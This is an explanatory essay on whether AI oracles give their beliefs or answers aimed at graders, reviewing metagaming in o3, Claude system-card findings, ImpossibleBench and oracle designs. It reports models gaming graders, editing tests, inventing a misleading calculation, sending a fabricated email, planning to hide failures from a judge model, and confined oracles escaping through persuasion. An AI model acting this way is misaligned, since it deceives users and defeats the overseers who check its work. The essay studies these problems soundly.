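Belief transfer would be a more serious problem here than with coding styles. An answer key is normally good evidence of the truth, so a model that learned the key's answer might reasonably change its mind about the bridge. The documents would have to make clear that the key is mistaken and that graders use it anyway, which is believable enough given how many real keys contain errors. The experimenters would also have to confirm that each copy still believed the right date. Asking once wouldn't be enough, because a copy might give the key's date without believing it. Asking in several settings, some like an exam and some like an ordinary conversation, would help.

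Nobody appears to have published such an experiment by early December 2026, although Højmark and colleagues have released their documents for others to adapt. The promise-breaking results give some reason to expect that o3's late checkpoint would have followed the answer key. But much of its training had rewarded it for finishing programming tasks, and we don't know how far a tendency learned on those tasks extends to factual questions, such as when a bridge opened.

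## What frontier models do in training, in tests and in use

Most of the evidence about the strongest models comes from observing them. Developers read what a model writes during training, test it before release and monitor some of its traffic afterwards. They can't deliberately create conflicts between truth and grader approval this way, but such conflicts sometimes arise by accident and leave a record of what the model did. Observation also gives some idea of how often these conflicts occur outside experiments designed to produce them.

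### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. It covers the same part of o3's training, before any safety training, that Højmark and colleagues studied. The term *metagaming* comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of its scenario, whether or not its guesses are correct.

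The researchers ran copies of the model saved during training on scenarios that tempt it to misbehave and on hard engineering tasks. Over the course of training, the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in a growing share of its attempts at the tempting scenarios, from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on such scenarios. It never wrote this on the engineering tasks, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a scenario where the model could falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

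In one attempt at a survey about its own ambitions, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning, "we only care about grade for this conversation." It also began to search its environment for a grader it assumed was there. The model increasingly used odd words, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard," for whatever might be assessing it, and the researchers found these only by reading many transcripts themselves.

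In two versions of a question-answering task, the model is told that it is being evaluated. Scoring above a threshold blocks its deployment in the first version, while scoring below it does so in the second. The model's reasoning about evaluation grew significantly during training only in the first version, which suggests that it hadn't simply picked up a phrase that it repeated in every test. Perhaps it had learned to look for the real grading rule when the incentives were puzzling, as they are when a developer refuses to deploy a model for doing well.

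Misbehaviour did not increase as the reasoning did. In the survey scenario, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started, and successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low throughout. The reasoning could still matter a good deal once the model's beliefs about the grader changed. For example, the late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of attempts under one set of documents and 9% under the other.

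OpenAI then compared this late checkpoint with the o3 it released, which had also gone through safety training.

| Scenario | Attempts with metagaming | Attempts with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that can't be completed | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log that the model can falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

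The researchers can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned to stop writing about its grader, because both would produce the same two numbers.

### Whether noticing a grader is a fault

Sceptics doubt that "metagaming", or reasoning "outside the narrative" of a scenario, is wrong. Any capable model infers where its input came from, and a scenario written by an AI safety researcher is often recognisable. Critics who object to such reasoning assume that the model could tell which inferences the scenario's author wanted. A model that tried to avoid metagaming would have to reason about what counts as metagaming, and that reasoning might itself be metagaming.

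A second objection accepts that reinforcement learning shapes models, but holds that it leaves them with a collection of reflexes that once scored well rather than a goal of winning approval, much as Turner's account would predict. Some users find that a Claude model will agree that its showy way of presenting work annoys them, and then keep doing it. A model that was flexibly pursuing approval, whether from those users or from an imagined judge, ought to adapt.

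The researchers concede that their concept of metagaming is loose, but they think it describes something real when a model that has been given a task starts working out who might be monitoring it. They had also said from the start that metagaming isn't harmful in itself. They found no transcripts in which the late checkpoint adopted a malicious persona, and no misaligned answers on two sets of questions that other researchers had used to detect such a persona. They answer the second objection with the experiments on invented documents, in which o3 changed its behaviour to suit a new belief about its grader. That is hard to describe as a reflex, and at least one prominent sceptic accepts it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of a model's ordinary behaviour works this way.

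The published transcripts can't settle this, because the researchers chose which ones to publish. They included one of the most confusing transcripts to show how hard such reasoning can be to interpret, and critics took that transcript as typical.

Rates from real traffic are better evidence, and they favour the sceptics. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI warns against comparing the two figures because they come from different models. But the reviewers could confirm metagaming only where the model had written it down and a monitor had flagged it.

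### Answers chosen for the grader in Claude's training

Anthropic reports similar observations in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each major model. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and scored the summaries for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers reviewed some of the results. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in a way that departed from the task's purpose. It sometimes guessed what a hidden test would catch and chose its submission accordingly, or worked out the scoring formula from a baseline score and optimised for it.

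The cases that matter most for an oracle are those where Opus 4.8 gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, or that it hadn't derived, because of what it assumed about the grader. An evaluation simulator would do the same. These Opus 4.8 cases make up an unstated share of the 0.1%.

The transcripts Anthropic publishes are milder. In one, an early version of the model had to schedule a social media post for a shop. The task didn't mention grading, but the model's reasoning included "what if the grader checks" for the shop's signature and a list of what the grader would probably look for. In another, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model's reasoning suggested that the grader's clock might be slow, and the model didn't ask what the user meant. Anthropic saw no clear examples of the final model reasoning this openly about a grader,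 and it considers the trend worrying mainly for future training.

Two months later, for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used the same summarising method on more than a million training transcripts. It found "a surprising number" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on. The usual grading of guesses would encourage the first behaviour. The second fits Friedl and colleagues' definition of a dishonest answer, provided the model had settled on the answer it considered most probable.

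Anthropic found a detailed example of the second habit while monitoring its internal traffic, which includes some evaluations. Opus 5 was answering a multiple-choice question about a person's net working capital and calculated 5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300, which wasn't one of the options. It tried to guess the answer key and chose option J, about 3,600. Writing out the liabilities would have exposed the mismatch, so it decided, "I'll omit the detailed current liabilities total." The user saw a short calculation that appeared to lead to 3,600.

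Much as in the question about the Orsby bridge, the model believes one answer and expects the key to contain another. Choosing J is defensible if the task is to name the option the examiner had in mind, but inventing a calculation is not, because it leads the reader to think the model had grounds it didn't have. Anthropic found answers at least this misleading about how the model had reached them in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That is reassuring about ordinary traffic, but most ordinary questions don't contain an error that forces the model to choose between the answer it believes and the one it expects in the key.

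Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that some environments for training the model to operate a computer accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments held out from training. Anthropic audited every environment of this type and removed the affected ones from future runs. The spread to new environments resembles what Khalifa and colleagues found with the Countdown puzzles, but it happened in a frontier model and was unintended.

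### Thoughts of a grader that the model doesn't write down

Anthropic also looked for signs of this reasoning inside Opus 4.8, using a *natural language autoencoder*, which translates a snapshot of a model's internal activity into a short text description. The researchers decoded the activity at fifty random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes, and had a Claude-based classifier judge whether each description was about a grader. In around 5% of episodes, they found awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt did mention grading, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

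Anthropic doesn't trust these figures as precise estimates, and a little arithmetic shows why. Fifty points is a small sample of a long episode. If a model is thinking about its grader at 1% of points, the chance of catching it at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39,$$

so the method would miss most such episodes. But false alarms accumulate too. If the decoder and classifier together were wrong about one point in a thousand, and one flagged point were enough to count an episode, they would flag

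$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

of episodes in which the model never thought about a grader at all. That is the whole of the reported rate. Anthropic says that other early experiments give it some confidence that the descriptions aren't simply invented.

Relying on Claude models to assess Claude adds another uncertainty. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Another Anthropic model's review of a draft of the assessment noted that none of the tests checked specifically for a model gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

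Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are a single model in two configurations, reports a more thorough study of a somewhat different version of that model on coding tasks. The researchers grouped the training environments by how much a model could gain from exploiting a model-based grader. Awareness of a grader was much more common in the high-risk group, where the potential gain was larger, and exploitative awareness appeared almost only there. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that about 24% of episodes in that group showed some awareness of a grader and about 6% showed the exploitative kind.

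A second method gave similar results. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it read "The Assistant is writing code:" and versions that added that it was in training and would be graded. The difference gives a direction in that activity that roughly represents being graded. Episodes flagged by the first method scored higher along this direction than other episodes from the same environments. This makes it less likely that the decoder's output was purely made up, although both methods might still respond to anything that looks like an exam.

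Awareness in the high-risk environments increased during training. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes, so a developer relying on it alone would have seen the trend but badly underestimated its size.

### Suppressing the thought

To test whether a model's thoughts about its grader affect its answers, the researchers suppressed the grader direction while the model worked on tasks from the high-risk environments. The model then earned less reward, and it less often labelled minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions.

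This is better evidence than any transcript, because the researchers changed the internal representation and the behaviour changed with it. But the change mostly affected how the model presented its solutions, and the researchers saw little difference in their substance or in the model's approach. Anthropic describes the effects as superficial and found no serious increase in misaligned tendencies.

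Presentation matters more for an oracle than for a coding agent. A programmer can run the code, but someone who can't check an answer has to rely on the assurances that come with it. An assurance that the model followed the instructions and marked its uncertain decisions is weaker evidence than it appears if the model includes it because graders like to read it.

The same study also partly supports the sceptics. Awareness of graders was low in transcripts of real internal use. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also have been triggering the habits. A mixture of reflexes and reasoning about graders would fit both results.

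### Tasks that no honest answer can pass

*ImpossibleBench*, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025), measures how often models cheat on programming tasks. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs, and changes each task's tests so that they conflict with the written description, for instance by altering one expected output. Such conflicts sometimes occur by accident in real tests. If the description asks for a function that doubles a number and a test requires 7 for an input of 3, no program can satisfy both. A model can pass only by violating the description, so its pass rate is also its rate of cheating.

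OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the impossible repairs in one version, and stronger models generally cheated more often than weaker ones. Their methods included editing the tests and redefining "equal" so that a comparison would succeed. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the cheating, and a strict instruction to stop and report any conflict greatly reduced it on the simpler problems. These models are from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

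Passing tests that conflict with the task description can still be an attempt to serve the user. In real projects the description is often out of date and the tests are right, so a model might reasonably treat the tests as better evidence of what the user wants. Redefining equality so that the tests pass is much harder to excuse.

Anthropic runs a test with the same logic on newer models. For example, the model may be asked to forward an email that doesn't exist. It should report the problem, but some models write the missing email and send it. Mythos 5 did this kind of thing slightly more often than Opus 4.8 and another recent Claude model under every system prompt tested, though the instructions did affect how often it happened.

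The newer models have become more honest on other tests. In one, the model must summarise a coding session that went partly wrong, for example because some tests failed, and the user doesn't ask about problems. Opus 4.8 left out important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, whose speculation about graders worried Anthropic, was therefore also the most honest model Anthropic had tested on this measure. The speculation may have little effect on behaviour, or the model may recognise the test and expect graders to reward honesty.

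Another experiment provides some evidence for the second explanation. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being tested or monitored, deception and important omissions became more common in simulated conversations. Suppressing unrelated directions had a similar but smaller effect, and suppression in general made the model's output worse, so awareness of being tested probably accounts for only part of the change. Anthropic tentatively suggests that this awareness may modestly increase the model's honesty.

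Not every later model has improved. When it judges the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert things it knows are false more often than recent Claude models do. On factual questions without access to sources, it declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. Anthropic also found that it is less likely than earlier models to claim it has completed a task when it hasn't.

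### Graders and approval in everyday use

A model may still face a grader after training. During internal use at Anthropic, Opus 4.8 worked in a system where another model acted as judge, reading the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and telling Opus 4.8 to continue if tests seemed to be failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and decided the judge was wrong about its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push earlier mentions of failure out of the part the judge read. Opus 4.8 may have been right about its solution, but the plan would have worked equally well if it had been wrong. Anthropic calls such attempts very rare.

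Research agents, which search the web and write reports with references, have a more ordinary version of this problem. A reader can see at a glance that a claim has a citation, but has to open the source to check whether it supports the claim. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of such systems by Pranav Narayanan Venkit, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025), found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. In a study of medical questions, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) found that even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements.

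These numbers show that a citation is weak evidence for a claim, but not why. A grader that rewards the presence of references would produce this pattern, and so would a model that reads long documents badly. Outsiders can't tell these causes apart because they don't know what the systems trained on or which answers their graders accepted. Testing the systems on questions where the supporting passage is short and plain would help, because poor reading should then matter less.

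OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT in late April 2025 and began to reverse it within days, after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. Unusually, the company explained how it had changed the reward. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

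The checks before release didn't prevent the mistake. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The trial was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too agreeable, because it relied on users' approval, which had also been part of the training reward. The episode shows that approval can shape a widely used model's answers at the expense of their quality, but not that the model had approval as a goal. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

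Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and objected to Turner's argument in 2022, is much more pessimistic about where training is heading. He has warned for years that this kind of training could lead to an AI takeover. In November 2026 he warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The observations from 2026 support the claim about gaming, at least in training environments with exploitable graders, but they offer much less support for the idea that gaming a grader could lead to seizing power. In the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic that Anthropic monitored, the models tried to get around restrictions in order to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception, though its monitoring might miss a model that was good at hiding it.

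## Oracle designs that rely on answers being beliefs

Researchers proposed oracle designs years before developers began training language models on graded answers. Most of these designs try to stop the oracle from manipulating its readers or escaping their control. Whether its answers would also be its beliefs depends on where the reward for an answer comes from.

### An AI that can only answer

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Because a superintelligent system might have flawed goals, they examined ways of controlling one, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Drawing on that work, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) listed some ways a confined oracle could still get out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. It could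 feign benevolence, offer bribes, or give answers whose consequences eventually led people to release it.

The 2012 definition limits what the system can do but doesn't specify what it is rewarded for. A developer could confine a model and train it entirely on raters' approval, and it would still count as an oracle. Confinement might limit the harm from some bad motives, but it is no reason to treat the model's answers as its beliefs.

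### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, and at least one possible answer would lead its readers to set it free, which would earn it the highest reward available. An oracle that can still collect reward after people read its answer will therefore give such an answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer removes this incentive, but then no reward depends on the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to be right.

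Their *counterfactual oracle* avoids this by earning reward only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose someone asks for a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives a number, and a random device then decides whether to erase it. Usually the device leaves the number alone, and the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before people see the number. Occasionally the device erases the number, so nobody ever sees it. An automatic system then waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.

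Let $F$ be the price, $o$ the answer and $E$ the event of an erasure, with $I_E$ equal to 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is $R = I_E\,S(F,o)$, where $S$ is a proper scoring rule whose best answer is the expected value of $F$. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E].$$

The oracle can't affect $P(E)$, so it does best by answering $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the price it expects if nobody reads its answer. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a message that would persuade its readers to release the oracle gets no reward in the 99 cases where they read it and a bad score in the one case where it is erased.

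*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the same argument as a diagram with two copies of the world. The oracle's answer influences the actual world, but the oracle's reward comes from the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the answer's effects on actual readers cannot change the reward. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning.

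The protection has a side effect on what an answer means. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, in a world where published forecasts raise profits. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle publishes a forecast of 6. The network's errors on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its errors on published ones did not. A forecaster that wanted to be right after publication would have said 10.5, because under the experiment's rule that forecast makes itself true:

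$$0.7\times 6 + 0.6\times 10.5 = 10.5.$$

The counterfactual oracle's 6 is its honest prediction for the case where nobody hears from it, but a reader could easily mistake it for a prediction of what will actually happen. Predicting that case is an advantage for warnings, because someone who asks about a coming shortage wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and hopes people will act on the forecast and make it wrong.

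### What the automatic score can still teach

The counterfactual oracle gets no reward for persuading a reader, but it can still get more reward by matching errors in the automatic score. The automatic system doesn't observe $F$ directly but records a value $f$ from a source chosen in advance, so the best answer is $\mathbb{E}[f\mid E]$. Suppose the question is how high a river will be next month, and the gauge reads 20 centimetres too high. An oracle that accounts for the fault and predicts a true height of 3.0 metres does best by answering 3.2. This is the learnable grader error of Theorem 5.1, and hiding the answer from people does not remove it. Armstrong and O'Rourke say their argument holds only if the validation system "is not vulnerable to manipulation".

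The oracle has little room for manipulation when it answers with a number, but far more when it writes an essay. The automatic system would need something like a language model to score the essay, so the oracle could earn reward by persuading that judge, or by fooling it with an opening phrase, even if no person read the essay. Debate might make the judge harder to fool, but the reward would still depend on its verdict.

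The design also works only for questions that later events settle. An answer about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer is erased. No future event will settle when the Orsby bridge opened, so the automatic system would have to look the date up, perhaps in the same faulty almanac. Training is also slow, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. With one erasure per hundred questions, 10,000 graded answers would take about a million questions. People also must not put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict what would happen after they read the second one's answer.

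Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal is the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose its answers from a short list of safe ones. People read every answer, so the oracle can be asked questions that have no automatic score. To find the most promising research project, for instance, a funder could back both the oracle's choice and a random project, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. The funder's assessment can be "entirely subjective", so the oracle is again rewarded for approval. It can't argue for its choice, but it can choose the project whose results will most impress the funder. Its answer can also make itself true, for example if investors buy a share because the oracle picked it and so raise the price.

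### Probabilities instead of approved answers

Scientist AI is meant to cover the questions that no later event will settle. The proposal comes from LawZero, an organisation founded by the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, and its original version appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its core is a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In the original argument, each question must have exactly one valid probability, because a system that could choose among several equally valid answers could use the choice to steer events.

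*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent account. Before training, a program rewrites the training text. It records measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs as facts, and nearly everything else as *communication acts*, which are records that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. For example, "The Orsby bridge opened in 1871" becomes "The almanac stated that the Orsby bridge opened in 1871", which is true even if the date is wrong.

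The Predictor must then explain why the claim appears in the almanac. For every claim in the data, training includes an unobserved variable for whether the claim is true, and the Predictor must assign it a probability. The target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability obtained by updating a broad starting distribution over possible worlds on the whole dataset.

As a toy case, suppose the bridge opened in either 1871 or 1874, and the two seem equally likely at first. The council minutes, which are right nine times in ten, give 1874. Three guidebooks give 1871, but all of them copied an almanac that is right seven times in ten. The odds in favour of 1874 are

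$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 3.9,$$

or a probability of about 79%. A model that imitated its documents would favour 1871, since three of the four say so. One that treated the guidebooks as independent sources would give 1874 only 41%. Working out who copied whom therefore changes the answer, and nobody has to grade the answer for the Predictor to learn this. In the full design, the Predictor would also have to infer how reliable each source is.

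No rater scores the Predictor, and the training rules forbid any signal that depends on what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on a question, and the Predictor evaluates each one and averages over the results. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too much. The guardrail uses predicted consequences, but it is not part of training.

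### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

Friedl and colleagues write that their results "likewise apply" to systems such as Scientist AI. They don't give a separate proof, but the argument behind Theorem 5.2 seems to carry over. One Predictor could give the probability that a statement is true, and another could give the probability that a careful investigator would call it true. If the investigator is right about every recorded fact, the two Predictors differ only on statements whose truth nobody has observed.

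Bengio and colleagues have a partial reply. Their training objective is supposed to reach its minimum only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question, including questions about unobserved statements. The second Predictor would have a higher loss than the first, so training wouldn't be indifferent between them, as Theorem 5.2 requires. They add that the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language. If a rationale looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of its steps should be inconsistent with one another, which the objective penalises.

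The reply depends on how good the training objective is, because consistency alone doesn't ensure that the Predictor adopts the intended meaning. The probabilities of the different dates that the almanac might give add up to one and obey every other law of probability, just as those of the actual date do. A Predictor that took "the bridge opened in 1871" to mean "the almanac says that it opened in 1871" could therefore be perfectly consistent. The data would count against this reading only if they contained something like a photograph of the bridge still unfinished at a later date. Bengio and colleagues rely on evidence of this kind. They expect a misreading to fit paraphrases, measurements and contradictory sources less well than the intended meaning does, so that the objective penalizes it more as the data grow. That seems likely for bridges, but it is less convincing for topics where the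 dataset never shows the investigator to be wrong.

They also acknowledge that the problem "is not fully resolved", because the Predictor could have internal representations that the Explainer never puts into words. Francis Rhys Ward, a joint first author of the impossibility paper, also co-wrote the Scientist AI paper, so the two groups may disagree less than the papers' titles suggest.

Accepted errors could also enter through the program that sorts the records, which acts much like a grader. If it wrongly filed the almanac's dates as facts, the training target would contain the errors, and the Predictor would learn them. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare, and would handle them with quality checks and by withholding uncertain answers.

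Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but doesn't address honesty. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both are small, because a disaster would take many coordinated errors that no training signal rewards. For example, if a harm needs 10,000 misjudgements, each with an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them is $10^{-20000}$. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence. A Predictor that had learned the single rule "report what a safety reviewer would conclude" could make all 10,000 misjudgements at once, so the case for a small probability depends on whether training favours any such rule.

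### How consistent current models already are

Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for Scientist AI and leave the algorithm for sorting the records, along with empirical tests, to future work. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven existing language models already have one of the properties that the design trains for. Each model saw some records, such as the track record of a news source, and answered related questions in separate conversations. If a model thinks that a source is careful with probability 0.6, and that its report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it isn't, it should put the report's truth at

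$$0.6\times 0.9 + 0.4\times 0.4 = 0.70.$$

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In all seven models, less consistent answers tended to be further from the truth, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign of error, and it can be measured without an answer key.

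Consistency is a weaker sign of truth. GPT-6.1 Sol's average inconsistency was 0.08 in log-odds, but its average error was 0.34, roughly eight percentage points for a probability near 50%. Even when its answers were nearly consistent, the average error was 0.25. The questions also gave the models no reason to please anyone, so the results don't show whether their stated probabilities would stay consistent, or honest, if a grader preferred a different answer.

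### Telling the model who is grading

Evaluation-Conditioned Training starts from the opposite assumption, that a model will learn about its graders whatever developers do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each training prompt contains a label for the feedback's quality or bias. The model learns to answer differently for different evaluators. When the model is used, the label describes an ideal evaluator that it never had in training.

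Their first experiment used imitation without reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on political articles written from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version saw the correct label for each article, one saw shuffled labels and one saw none. They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair asking for opposite sides of one political topic. They gave the two versions trained with labels the label "UNBIASED" and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each model treated both sides equally well.

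| Model | Even-handed pairs of articles |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| No extra training | 82.0% |

Correct labels prevented a little less than half of the damage that the biased articles did. The untrained model did best, although it also refused more often. Another Claude model wrote the training articles, so the judge may have favoured a familiar style. Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

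The second experiment is closer to the problem of approval. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to judge whether the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for correcting the user and $s$ for agreeing. During training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label described how readily the evaluator agreed with the user. In the final test, the label was 0%.

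Without labels, the trained model wrongly agreed 47.9% of the time and had an accuracy of 51.5%, about the same as before training. With correct labels, wrong agreement fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose to 73.8%. These are averages over nine runs. In six, the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it remained sycophantic.

The reward explains much of this and makes the result less impressive. Whenever $s$ was below 1, correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing. If $s$ was spread evenly over its range, a model that couldn't see the label would receive an average reward of 1 either way, so it had no incentive to change. A model that could see the label had often received more reward for the truth under the stricter labels. Telling the truth under the 0% label therefore continued a pattern that training had already rewarded. An oracle would have the harder task of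 answering correctly for an evaluator who knows more than any grader it had in training.

In effect, the method deliberately trains the model to simulate an evaluator, then changes which evaluator it simulates. If the model takes "ideal" to mean an evaluator who is never wrong, its best answer is its own best guess at the truth, so simulating the evaluator means answering honestly. If it takes "ideal" to mean the most careful human grader it knows of, it will copy that grader's mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues expected when better graders labelled the SmartVault examples. Testing on sums can't distinguish these two readings, because a careful person gets every sum right.

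Making a model so responsive to its graders is also risky. Wrong agreement rose again when the label described a more permissive evaluator, and a user or a stray line in a document might supply such a description by accident. The model may also not believe the label, which is a claim in the prompt. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 sometimes suspected that statements about its grader were a trap. A strong model could similarly conclude that its real evaluator was far from ideal.

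### The designs beside a reasoning model

Most people who want an oracle today use a reasoning model trained partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This training resembles the counterfactual oracle in that the answer key exists before the model answers and no reader influences the grade. A reward from users' thumbs-up ratings, like the one OpenAI added before ChatGPT became sycophantic, works the opposite way, because only answers that somebody has read can earn it.

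The table shows which of the three targets each design rewards.

| Design | Where the reward comes from | Being correct | Passing a flawed check | Persuading a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle as defined in 2012 | Left open | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Counterfactual oracle | An automatic score for unread answers | Yes, if the score is accurate | Yes, where the score's errors are predictable | No |
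| Low-bandwidth oracle | Later events or people's assessments | Yes, if the assessment is accurate | Yes | Only through the choice from a list |
| Scientist AI | Fit to a fixed dataset, and consistency | Yes, if the records are sorted correctly and statements keep their meaning | Yes, where errors are filed as facts | No |
| Evaluation-Conditioned Training | Graders described in the prompt | Yes, for graders who prefer the truth | Yes, when the label describes such a check | Yes, when the label describes such a reader |
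| Reasoning model trained by RLVR | A checker | Yes, where the checker is right | Yes, where its errors are predictable | Not by the checker, but often by judges or raters in the same run |

A "no" in the last column means the design doesn't reward persuasion, but a model might still have learned to persuade in earlier training. A counterfactual oracle built from a pretrained language model would already know how people argue for things they can't support. If it answered only with numbers, it would have little opportunity to argue this way. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start Scientist AI from a pretrained language model, although they think experiments that do so could be informative. Training from scratch avoids inherited habits, but developers would have to repeat most of the training that makes current models useful.

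For forecasts, developers could get much of the counterfactual oracle's protection without erasing any answers, by training a model on questions about events that took place after its pretraining text ends but before the reinforcement learning begins. The outcomes are already fixed, so no answer can change them, and the developers can grade every answer instead of one in a hundred. Errors in the recorded outcomes would remain, such as those from the river gauge that reads 20 centimetres too high.
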